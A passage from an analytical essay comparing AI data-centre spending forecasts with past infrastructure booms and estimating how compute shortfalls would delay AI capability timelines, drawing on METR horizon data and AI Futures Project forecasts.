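| 2026 | 527 | 777 (estimate) | 32% |

Analysts' forecast of 20 per cent growth in 2024 was not obviously too low when they made it. Spending had fallen by 3 per cent in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion, so the forecast already assumed a recovery. The forecast for 2025 is harder to justify, because spending had just grown by 56 per cent.

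Forecasts made further ahead were less accurate. Late in 2025, Michael Barton of the investment firm Coatue noted in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* that the consensus forecast for 2026 spending had reached about $518 billion, 65 per cent more than at the beginning of the year. Analysts had therefore started 2025 expecting about $314 billion for 2026, roughly two fifths of what the companies now look likely to spend. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) found that analysts had raised their first estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183 per cent across the five companies, compared with 33 per cent in a typical year of the past decade. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

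The companies also underestimated their own spending. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a little over $640 billion between them. Fitzgerald calculates that by October their plans had reached $720 billion to $740 billion.

One method that came close was to compare AI spending with earlier technology booms as a share of the economy. Goldman Sachs did this in December 2025 and calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms peak of the late 1990s, which suggested their spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. The estimate was good because investors were behaving as they had in the fibre boom.

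Analysts expect the growth to stop after 2027, when the consensus in Vanguard's figures reaches about $1.1 trillion, and spending to stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar total, $5.3 trillion of further spending by 2030, and warns of the shift from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending. That shift has begun, and the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70 per cent from a year earlier to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta.

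Other forecasters expect faster growth. The research firm TrendForce predicts that nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60 per cent more than in 2026. It had previously predicted growth of 50 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

### McKinsey, the US government and "AI 2027"

The consulting firm McKinsey published projections of American data-centre capacity to 2030 in March, September and December 2024, and Xie and colleagues show that each was higher than the one before. They attribute the increases to new information, which may be right. An unbiased forecaster should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so two upward revisions in a row would still happen by chance one time in four. Wall Street's long run of upward revisions is much stronger evidence of bias. Nobody will know until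 2030 whether McKinsey's last projection was too low or too high.

The US Department of Energy projects that American data centres will use 325 billion to 580 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 58 billion in 2014 and 176 billion in 2023, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025). Use grew by about 13 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023. Growth at the same rate would reach the low end of the range in 2028, while the high end would require 27 per cent a year.

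Chip sales suggest that the low end of 325 billion kilowatt-hours is too low. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If 72 per cent of those chips are in the United States and draw half of that power on average, they use about 95 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Adding this to the 2023 figure gives about 270 billion, minus whatever AI chips were already using in 2023. Electricity use would then need to grow only modestly over the next three years to reach 325 billion, and chip sales are still rising fast. This estimate depends on the assumed average power draw and on buyers having installed the chips they bought. The EIA's forecast for Texas, by contrast, was probably too high.

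The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Its *Compute Forecast* models bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing performance. It predicted that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to December 2027, a tenfold increase to 100 million H100 equivalents.

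The forecasters allowed for limits on supply, but compute has so far grown a little faster than they predicted. Epoch estimates that total compute tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At 2.6-fold a year, the increase by December 2027 would be nearly 14-fold, compared with the tenfold increase they forecast.

The AI Futures Project later graded its AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that events in 2025 had moved at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. This range combines many kinds of prediction, including coding test scores, so it does not measure the accuracy of the compute forecast alone. The average is 75 per cent if each prediction, rather than each category, counts equally. The group also expected growth in training compute to slow.

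### Planned and completed data centres in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the data centres planned for 2026 with those that opened. Partial evidence shows that companies spent more than they had planned, while many construction projects fell behind, including dozens that RegLayer found delayed, withdrawn or blocked. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

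Rising costs can increase spending without adding capacity, as with the railways of the 1840s. A delayed site also ties up money for longer, and a company can buy chips before it has a building for them. Epoch's compute series counts chips sold, some of which may not have power yet.

The biggest projects have done well. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Epoch AI estimated it at about 80,000 H100 equivalents. The record reached 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that one Indiana site, built by Amazon for Anthropic, had roughly 700,000. These figures are a poor guide to the average project because they include only completed sites.

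Power at the largest site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than compute. Power has grown about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.3-fold, so each watt yields roughly 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier.

### Cautious forecasters and confident investors

Forecasts of dollars and of chips have mostly been too low, and forecasts that relied on power requests have mostly been too high. Incentives partly explain this. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent the day after it raised its 2026 spending plan to as much as $205 billion, Barron's reports. Managers therefore have a reason to announce a modest plan and raise it later, and analysts who stay close to companies' plans will also forecast too little spending. A utility that owns its power stations, by contrast, has little to gain from doubting a developer's request, London Economics International observes, because it earns a return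 on what it builds and can often pass the cost of unused capacity to its other customers.

Analysts may also be herding. An analyst who had predicted 56 per cent growth for 2024, after a year of decline, would have looked foolish if spending had stayed flat. Those who predicted 20 per cent were wrong as a group, and so had the safety in numbers that Scharfstein and Stein describe. But analysts who had never seen each other's work could have made the same error by reading the same company announcements. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations because they omit how far individual analysts disagreed and who changed their forecasts after whom.

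When forecasters herd toward caution, they do not offset investors' herding toward spending. Suppose customers will support $500 billion of spending. Analysts, staying close to one another, forecast $530 billion, while companies afraid of falling behind their rivals spend $780 billion. The analysts look far too cautious, and people learn to discount their forecasts, although $530 billion was close to what demand justified. The three years of low forecasts show that analysts misjudged how much companies would spend, but not that the spending was justified.

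The spending may have been justified. The economist Jessica Wachter told Barron's that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth already shows that people will pay for their services, and that worries about the spending are probably overblown. Analysts who underestimated demand would also have underestimated spending, even without herding.

After three years of forecasts that were too low, forecasters are under pressure to aim higher, and some are doing so. In October 2026, TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 while lenders were tightening credit. Adding a third to the consensus would have greatly improved the forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026. If lenders keep retreating, the same adjustment to the 2028 forecasts would replace underestimation with the mistake of assuming that past growth will continue.

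## What the cases share and where they differ

A forecaster who raises next year's figure by a third because the last three forecasts were too low assumes the recent pattern will continue. Forecasters in earlier booms made the same assumption, and the table lists their main errors. The AI row is unfinished because companies are still building most of the capacity they have promised.

| Case | Demand error | Delivery error | Continuation error |
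|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | New lines earned at least a third less than forecast | About half of the authorised miles were open by 1850 | Spending fell by more than three quarters in four years |
| American fibre, 1996–2002 | The 100-day claim overstated traffic more than a thousandfold | Hardly any between cities | Funding dried up soon after O'Dell predicted millionfold growth |
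| Cryptocurrency mining, 2017–2025 | Nvidia sold $18 million of mining chips after forecasting $100 million | Texas miners added about half the expected load, in over twice the time | ERCOT planned for 25 GW by 2032; miners used 3.7 GW in early 2025 |
| Ohio power requests, 2023–2026 | Not yet known | Developers signed for 15 to 19% of the power they had requested | Not yet known |
| AI data centres since 2023 | Not yet known | Spending beat forecasts, but many sites are late | Lenders tightened credit in autumn 2026; the effect is not yet known |

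The railway row leaves out the lines of the 1830s, which came close to their revenue forecasts once the economy recovered.

A large error in forecasting how much will be built does not imply a large error in forecasting demand, or vice versa. Fibre companies built nearly everything they had planned between cities but had far too few customers. Data centre developers in Ohio dropped most of their requests while AI companies were short of computing. A forecaster who cuts a queue of requests by four fifths has corrected only for projects that won't be built, and the remaining data centres could still lack customers.

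### How the errors recur

The exaggerated growth rates began as correct measurements. Daily passengers between Liverpool and Manchester more than doubled, Internet traffic doubled about every 112 days in 1995 and 1996, and AI compute sales grew sixfold in 2023. Anyone who extended the sixfold rate to 2026 would have been badly wrong. All three figures come from the period when a new service first reached the public. The exaggerated versions were harder to correct because anyone who checked the original measurements would have found them true.

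Forecasters also relied on whatever was easiest to count. Railway writers counted passengers, though investors needed revenue figures, and UUNET's managers quoted capacity to listeners who wanted traffic figures. Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* describes how dot-com investors valued companies by visits to their websites. In February 2000, 13 months before it closed, the online toyshop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, a third more than Toys "R" Us, although its 1999 revenue equaled one day of sales at Toys "R" Us.

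The investment firm Payden & Rygel thinks AI is different because investors can now observe demand by looking at how much computing power developers use to train and run models. But developers pay for some of that computing with investors' money, so their usage partly reflects investors' confidence. Payments from outside customers are a much more useful measure of demand, but they are harder to find out.

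Several forecasters often counted the same customer. Railway companies counted the same travellers, utilities count the same data centre, and several builders now expect large payments from OpenAI. Each forecast can be reasonable by itself, and the mistake appears only when someone adds the forecasts together, which nobody was responsible for doing in 1845.

People could have checked the forecasts against data they already had, such as tax records on stage-coaches, Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic estimates, and the total power used by the world's bitcoin miners. Knowing about earlier bubbles was not enough. Charles Mackay published the best-known book on financial manias in 1841, but Odlyzko found that Mackay then decided the railways were different. AI investors have a further problem, because some of the relevant data is off the balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a finding by the ratings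 agency Moody's that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets.

### Size as a share of national output

The simplest way to compare booms is to divide average annual investment by the country's output in the same years. Van Nieuwerburgh did this for American booms in March 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that he had revised some of the results by September.

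| Boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | – |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | – |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

AI's share is more than three times that of telecoms in both drafts. Its lead over the railways is less certain. It is about a sixth in the March draft and 60 per cent in the September draft. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips and other computing equipment, which make up two thirds of the cost of a site. Without them, AI's share would be about 1.2 per cent, roughly half that of the railways.

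The railway and telecoms figures also record money that companies spent, while the AI figure is a capacity forecast converted into dollars. Van Nieuwerburgh has already discounted it, since his model assumes that developers will never finish 227 of the 527 gigawatts it covers. Even so, spending would have to rise a long way to meet the forecast. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure took about 0.8 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout 2025 and 2026, spending would have to average about 4.6 per cent of output over the next six years to reach 3.63 per cent overall. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI, which published the estimate, counts only computer spending above the earlier trend and does not list power infrastructure among its categories.

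Comparing one boom's peak with another's average is also misleading. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, says American railway construction averaged about 2.5 per cent of output in the 1870s and 1880s but peaked at nearly 5 per cent in the early 1870s. Britain's 7 per cent in 1847 was also a peak. The AI projection would therefore set an American record for a sustained average, though railway building may have taken a larger share of output in some single years.

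### How long the assets last

Railway track laid in the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s, and carriers still use much of the fibre they laid in the 1990s. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI chips have useful lives of one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and better chips replace them.

Long-lived assets gave earlier investors time for demand to catch up. British railways took until 1856 to regain their 1845 revenue per mile, and American fibre took roughly eight years of demand growth to fill. A chip installed in 2027 won't stay useful long enough for its owner to wait eight years for customers. The land, buildings and power connections can stay useful longer, but they account for only a third of the cost, and even they may become outdated quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that older server racks often drew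 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100, so many existing buildings would need extensive refitting.

Because chips have short lives, a cut in funding can also shrink capacity. Suppose companies install 10 gigawatts of chips a year and each chip lasts four years, so capacity levels off at 40 gigawatts. If funding then halves, capacity falls to 20 gigawatts within four years, whereas a railway network that loses its funding only stops growing. The same continuation error could therefore be larger in an AI forecast than in a railway forecast.

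The fall would probably be gentler than this. An owner can keep an old chip running as long as customers pay more than it costs to run, as bitcoin miners do with old machines. If companies buy fewer new chips, old ones face less competition and stay useful longer. Retiring chips also shortens a glut, because surplus capacity disappears within a few years even if demand stays flat.

### What happens to the leftovers

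Payden & Rygel expect that an AI bust would leave cheap computing that would help new businesses, much as cheap bandwidth helped YouTube. Kshirsagar doubts this, arguing that a bankrupt data centre full of two-year-old H100s would be worth little to a newcomer competing with companies that run the latest chips.

The mining bust gives some support to both, because AI companies wanted the miners' sites but had no use for their machines. AI chips are more adaptable than mining machines, since they can run many kinds of model and some scientific software. A newcomer could use them for work that doesn't need the newest hardware, though probably not to train a model that rivals the leading ones.

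Kshirsagar also thinks AI companies could keep more of the value they create than earlier infrastructure owners did. American railways charged by weight and distance, and regulators eventually limited their rates, so farmers kept most of the gains from reaching larger markets. No regulator caps what AI companies charge for each use of a model. AI companies can also see which of their customers' products succeed and compete with those products. But software developers on OpenRouter readily drop a model for a newer one. If business customers switch as easily, competition will hold prices down and could cause what EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls a profitability bust, in which the economy gains but investors don't.

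### Who carries the loss

Shareholders supplied most of the money for Britain's railways. They had promised to pay in instalments, so construction peaked two years after share prices did. Ahamed writes that American railways in the 1870s raised more than three quarters of their money from bonds and had to keep finding new buyers for them.

Jay Cooke, then America's most prominent banker, committed to raising $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railway from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million and was lending the railway money that his bank's depositors could withdraw on demand. In September the big New York banks stopped lending to him and his bank closed. Within two years a third of American railway bonds no longer paid interest, and construction of new lines had stopped.

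Among AI builders, hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction with their own cash, so they could keep building for a while after investors lose confidence. Neoclouds and developers depend on the next loan, as Cooke did. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that owners will supply about 60 per cent of the money and lenders 40. But the owners' money mostly buys chips, while the loans mostly pay for buildings and power equipment, often covering 70 to 80 per cent of their cost.

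The hyperscalers' advantage is shrinking as they borrow more. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. American shale-oil companies also spent more than their operating cash flow in the 2010s, according to Payden & Rygel, and borrowed the difference until the oil price collapsed in 2014.

### Physical limits on overbuilding

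Fibre companies had enough factory capacity to build too much, and better lasers then multiplied the capacity of the fibre they had laid. AI builders, by contrast, can't get enough advanced chips, memory or power. Payden & Rygel put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip manufacturing at 90 per cent, and think the scarcity of manufacturing expertise makes a sudden price collapse from oversupply less likely.

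Such limits protect some investors and hurt others. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a shortage raises the value of data centres that are already running, because fewer competitors open. But a lender to an unfinished site may not be repaid if the chips never arrive. The limits also don't apply to software, which can get more work out of the same chips.

Payden & Rygel also argue against the railway comparison on the grounds that there is probably only one efficient railway route between London and Manchester, so a second line is largely wasted, whereas every data centre adds computing that somebody can use. That is true for users, but the owner's revenue depends on the price, and the price of fibre capacity collapsed even though anybody could use it.

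### Are these booms a fair guide?

Odlyzko, whose research supplies much of the evidence on railways and fibre, doubts that either is a useful guide to generative AI. The best reason to doubt it is that AI already has paying customers. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, whereas companies in past busts built ahead of their customers. To cover the cost of the data centres committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, or about 2.7-fold over that period. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that, but the whole industry would have to sustain the 64 per cent rate.

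Famous busts are also a biased sample. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diets of champion racehorses without asking what the losers ate. They examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never attracted speculators, and concluded that four things make a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about how companies will make money from the technology
- companies whose fortunes depend on that technology alone
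- a persuasive story that leads investors to the same belief
- inexperienced investors

AI has had the first three. The fourth is harder to judge because the largest spenders are experienced companies using their own money. However, the *Financial Times* found that some suppliers building data centres were inexperienced.

Buildouts do not always end in a crash. Payden & Rygel recall that for years in the 2010s sceptics thought spending on cloud computing was excessive, but no crash followed. Odlyzko (2024) writes in *Bagehot's giant bubble failure* that historians have basically ignored a huge British investment mania of the 1860s, although they have studied the banking crisis it led to.

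Warren and Gildea avoid some of this bias by starting from nearly 800 technologies. About 200 of them had booms that required physical construction, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. But a bust can happen even when the capacity forecast was right. Shares in the railways of the 1830s collapsed, but the lines then opened and paid well. The three-in-four figure therefore gives investors reason to worry about share prices, but it is much weaker evidence that fewer data centres will be built.

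Forecasts can also be badly wrong without a boom. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) summarises a study of 210 transport projects in 14 countries by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Forecasters overestimated passengers on nine in ten rail projects, by 106 per cent on average. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent. Neither rail nor road forecasts had become more accurate in 30 years. Flyvbjerg thought promoters routinely overstated benefits and understated costs to get their projects approved.

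The promoters of 1845 overestimated the revenue of their lines by at least half. The average modern rail planner may do worse, although the modern average is for passengers rather than revenue, and a few projects with enormous errors raise it. Ordinary projects produce errors just as large, so a large demand error is poor evidence of herding.

### What survives the objections

Some of the lessons hold even if AI does not resemble a railway. A customer can make a payment only once, even if several companies include it in their forecasts, so comparing the sum of those forecasts with what customers could spend is a fair test in any industry. The delivery rates in Ohio and Texas come from data centres, so Flyvbjerg's objection does not apply to them.

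His findings suggest that anyone using a promoter's demand forecast should discount it even in a calm year. They don't justify discounting every forecast, because some forecasters, such as Wall Street analysts, have mostly forecast too low.

Herding may still explain why so many projects with poor forecasts get money at the same time. One overoptimistic railway forecast produces one disappointing line, but in the 1840s investors paid for thousands of miles of track within a few years. Many of the lines competed for the same passengers, and the losses came at about the same time.

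## What a wrong buildout forecast does to AI timelines

A wrong forecast of AI compute misleads investors and also the governments, AI companies and safety researchers who plan around AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability. Most timelines assume that developers will keep getting more compute. If they get less than assumed, the ability arrives later. How much later depends on whether compute falls short once or keeps growing more slowly.

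### From compute to ability

Developers use compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency. Under this method, doubling algorithmic efficiency is equivalent to doubling training compute.

Forecasters also need a measure of AI ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) project how the horizon would change if compute growth slowed.

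Their model starts with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function, and k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, while the A^β term slows it down because improvements get harder to find as A grows.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of something that doubles every year makes it double every two years, or grow 1.41-fold a year.

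If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth of A settles down too. When A grows slowly, E^λ outruns A^β and progress speeds up, and when A grows quickly, progress slows. The two balance when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E. At recent rates of compute growth, this takes only months. Suppose developers also split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the same rate. Then:

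growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1 per cent. It could in principle change as models get bigger, but the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the equation, this is possible only if γ was constant too. Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't improve. If experimental compute also grows tenfold and algorithms improve accordingly, the horizon becomes about 7.7 times as long.

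### The test on Llama and Qwen

Compute growth never slowed between 2019 and 2025, so there is no direct evidence from that period of what a slowdown does. Whitfill and colleagues instead compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences in horizon within a family mostly reflect training compute. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

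After allowing each model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation across 30 data points, which covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The largest models fell below the line. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the biggest models had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9 per cent.

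A curve that flattens as compute rises fitted even better, at 97.2 per cent. If returns to compute do diminish in this way, a slowdown delays the one-week horizon in the group's projection by seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The test also covers only the link between training compute and the horizon, not the more doubtful assumption that better algorithms depend on experimental compute alone.

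### One month of work, in 2033 or 2027

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. In that forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, AI then reaches a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers have to make more of the progress towards them after the slowdown begins.

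The starting point has since changed a lot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A working month, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings beyond that. The table shows how long after that November each milestone would arrive under two scenarios, one in which the trend continues and one in which compute growth halves immediately and horizon growth follows.

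| Horizon | Doublings needed | Trend continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 45 months |

If the trend holds, the one-month horizon would arrive around September 2027. OpenAI's plan had its compute growth slowing in about 2028, so that slowdown would now barely delay this milestone. A compute slowdown can therefore have little effect on the forecast for an ability that arrives before it.

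The three kinds of forecasting error also affect timelines differently. Suppose a shortage of transformers leaves developers with half the compute they expected, and growth then resumes at 2.5-fold a year. Compute doubles in nine months at that rate, so in the model every later milestone arrives nine months late. A delivery error of this sort hurts a forecaster's reputation but moves the timeline by less than a year.

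A continuation error does more harm because the delay grows for more distant milestones, from 9.5 months for the one-month horizon to nearly two years for the one-year horizon. A demand error has no direct effect, since weak revenue delays new abilities only when lenders or managers respond by cutting funding for compute.

### A crash in purchases is not a crash in compute

If funding falls, companies buy fewer new chips, but developers can still use the old ones. Suppose that companies buy 1 unit of compute in 2024, 2.5 in 2025 and 6.25 in 2026, for a total stock of 9.75. If purchases kept growing at that rate, companies would buy 15.6 units in 2027, and the stock would grow by 160 per cent. If a funding crash instead halved purchases from their 2026 level, companies would buy 3.1 units, and the stock would still grow by 32 per cent.

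Chip sales would fall by half, but the stock of chips would still grow, at 29 per cent of its earlier rate in logarithmic terms. If horizons followed the stock exactly, they would double about once a year instead of every 3.6 months. That is a severe slowdown, but models would still be improving, though someone reading news reports of the fall in sales might conclude that AI had gone backwards.

The example halves the compute that companies buy. Halving their spending would have a smaller effect, because each dollar buys more compute every year.

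### Why horizons sped up while chip sales slowed

Global chip sales, measured in compute, grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. If the horizon had followed them, its growth rate would have halved and it would now double about every 14 months. It actually doubles about four times as fast. This difference would refute the model if the two series could be compared directly, but there are good reasons not to do so.

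Whitfill and colleagues' equation concerns the training company's compute, which can grow much faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers use less than half of all AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing theirs faster than the world total. If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year and one company's share rises from 10 to 20 per cent, that company's compute grows fivefold. A company's share can't rise for ever, and Epoch AI expects that the top companies may capture much more of the total within a few years, after which their growth would depend on the whole industry's.

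Developers also now use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Because this share was small at first, developers could increase it much faster than their overall compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in horizons would fall back in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning came to use a large share of compute. That had not happened by METR's November estimate, which put the doubling time at 3.6 months, still about tenfold growth a year.

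Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR measures its time horizon mostly on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports results on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

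Measurements of the time horizon's length are more uncertain than measurements of its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would move the one-month milestone by about four months either way.

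Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which would mean the gap is widening. For anyone using a timeline to predict when AI will do a company's research, this gap is at least as much of a concern as the buildout forecast.

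### AI that speeds up AI research

A more damaging test uses one company's data. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining benchmark results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster improvement. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

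If that is right, horizon growth is not proportional to compute growth, because Anthropic's progress doubled without a matching rise in the growth of its training compute. Whitfill and colleagues had warned of this limit. Their equation for algorithms leaves out researchers, so it excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips.

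METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, on an index that combines benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also thought that AI's help probably did not explain all of the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

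Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers to their model, giving labour two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and assuming that staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If AI did much of the research and multiplied the amount of research labour tenfold a year, the same formula would put horizon growth less than a tenth below the old trend, even with compute growth halved.

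This is too optimistic, because AI researchers run on chips. A company short of compute has to choose between running more AI researchers and running the experiments they propose. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that this could delay a runaway even after companies had automated their research. AI's help makes timelines less sensitive to a buildout error, but nobody has measured by how much.

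### How two groups treat a funding slowdown

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasts around METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, a pace the project's "AI 2027" scenario had placed five months later. Their model had put the chance of reaching that pace by November 2026 below 4 per cent, even with the most aggressive author's settings.

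The update's authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the world's best people. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

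These forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A government-ordered pause would break that condition, but a wave of failed loans would not, because nobody would have chosen it. The 2027 dates should therefore already allow for the risk of a funding crash, but most of the simple methods behind them don't model one. They extend recent trends in the quality of AI's research decisions, in how much AI speeds up staff, or in the share of Anthropic's work that it has automated, and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, since METR's estimate and at least one of the extrapolations depend on data from the same company.

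When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in February 2026, it calculated that the takeoff to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at its 2025 pace. It expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would push those dates later before counting any help from AI. Two months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A moderate compute shortfall would have moved the group's timelines less than evidence about how fast AI is improving, which has moved them by a year or more.

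Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue to 2030, and names investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why they might not. The others are tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI automating much of its own development. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI described how funding could slow without a panic. They argued that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will prefer to build a little, deploy the product, and check the revenue before deciding whether to build more. Each round takes longer than the last because bigger projects take longer to finish.

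The two groups differ partly because they are forecasting different years. Lenders would have to cut back very quickly to prevent what the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, but they have plenty of time to change what happens in 2030.

Investors and forecasters may also be reinforcing one another's beliefs. An investor who believes that superhuman researchers will arrive in 2027 has a strong reason to pay for more compute. If a forecaster then treats that compute as evidence of fast progress, the new forecast is based partly on the investor's belief in an earlier one. No published test shows how strong this effect is.

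### Why a crash would matter more for the 2030s

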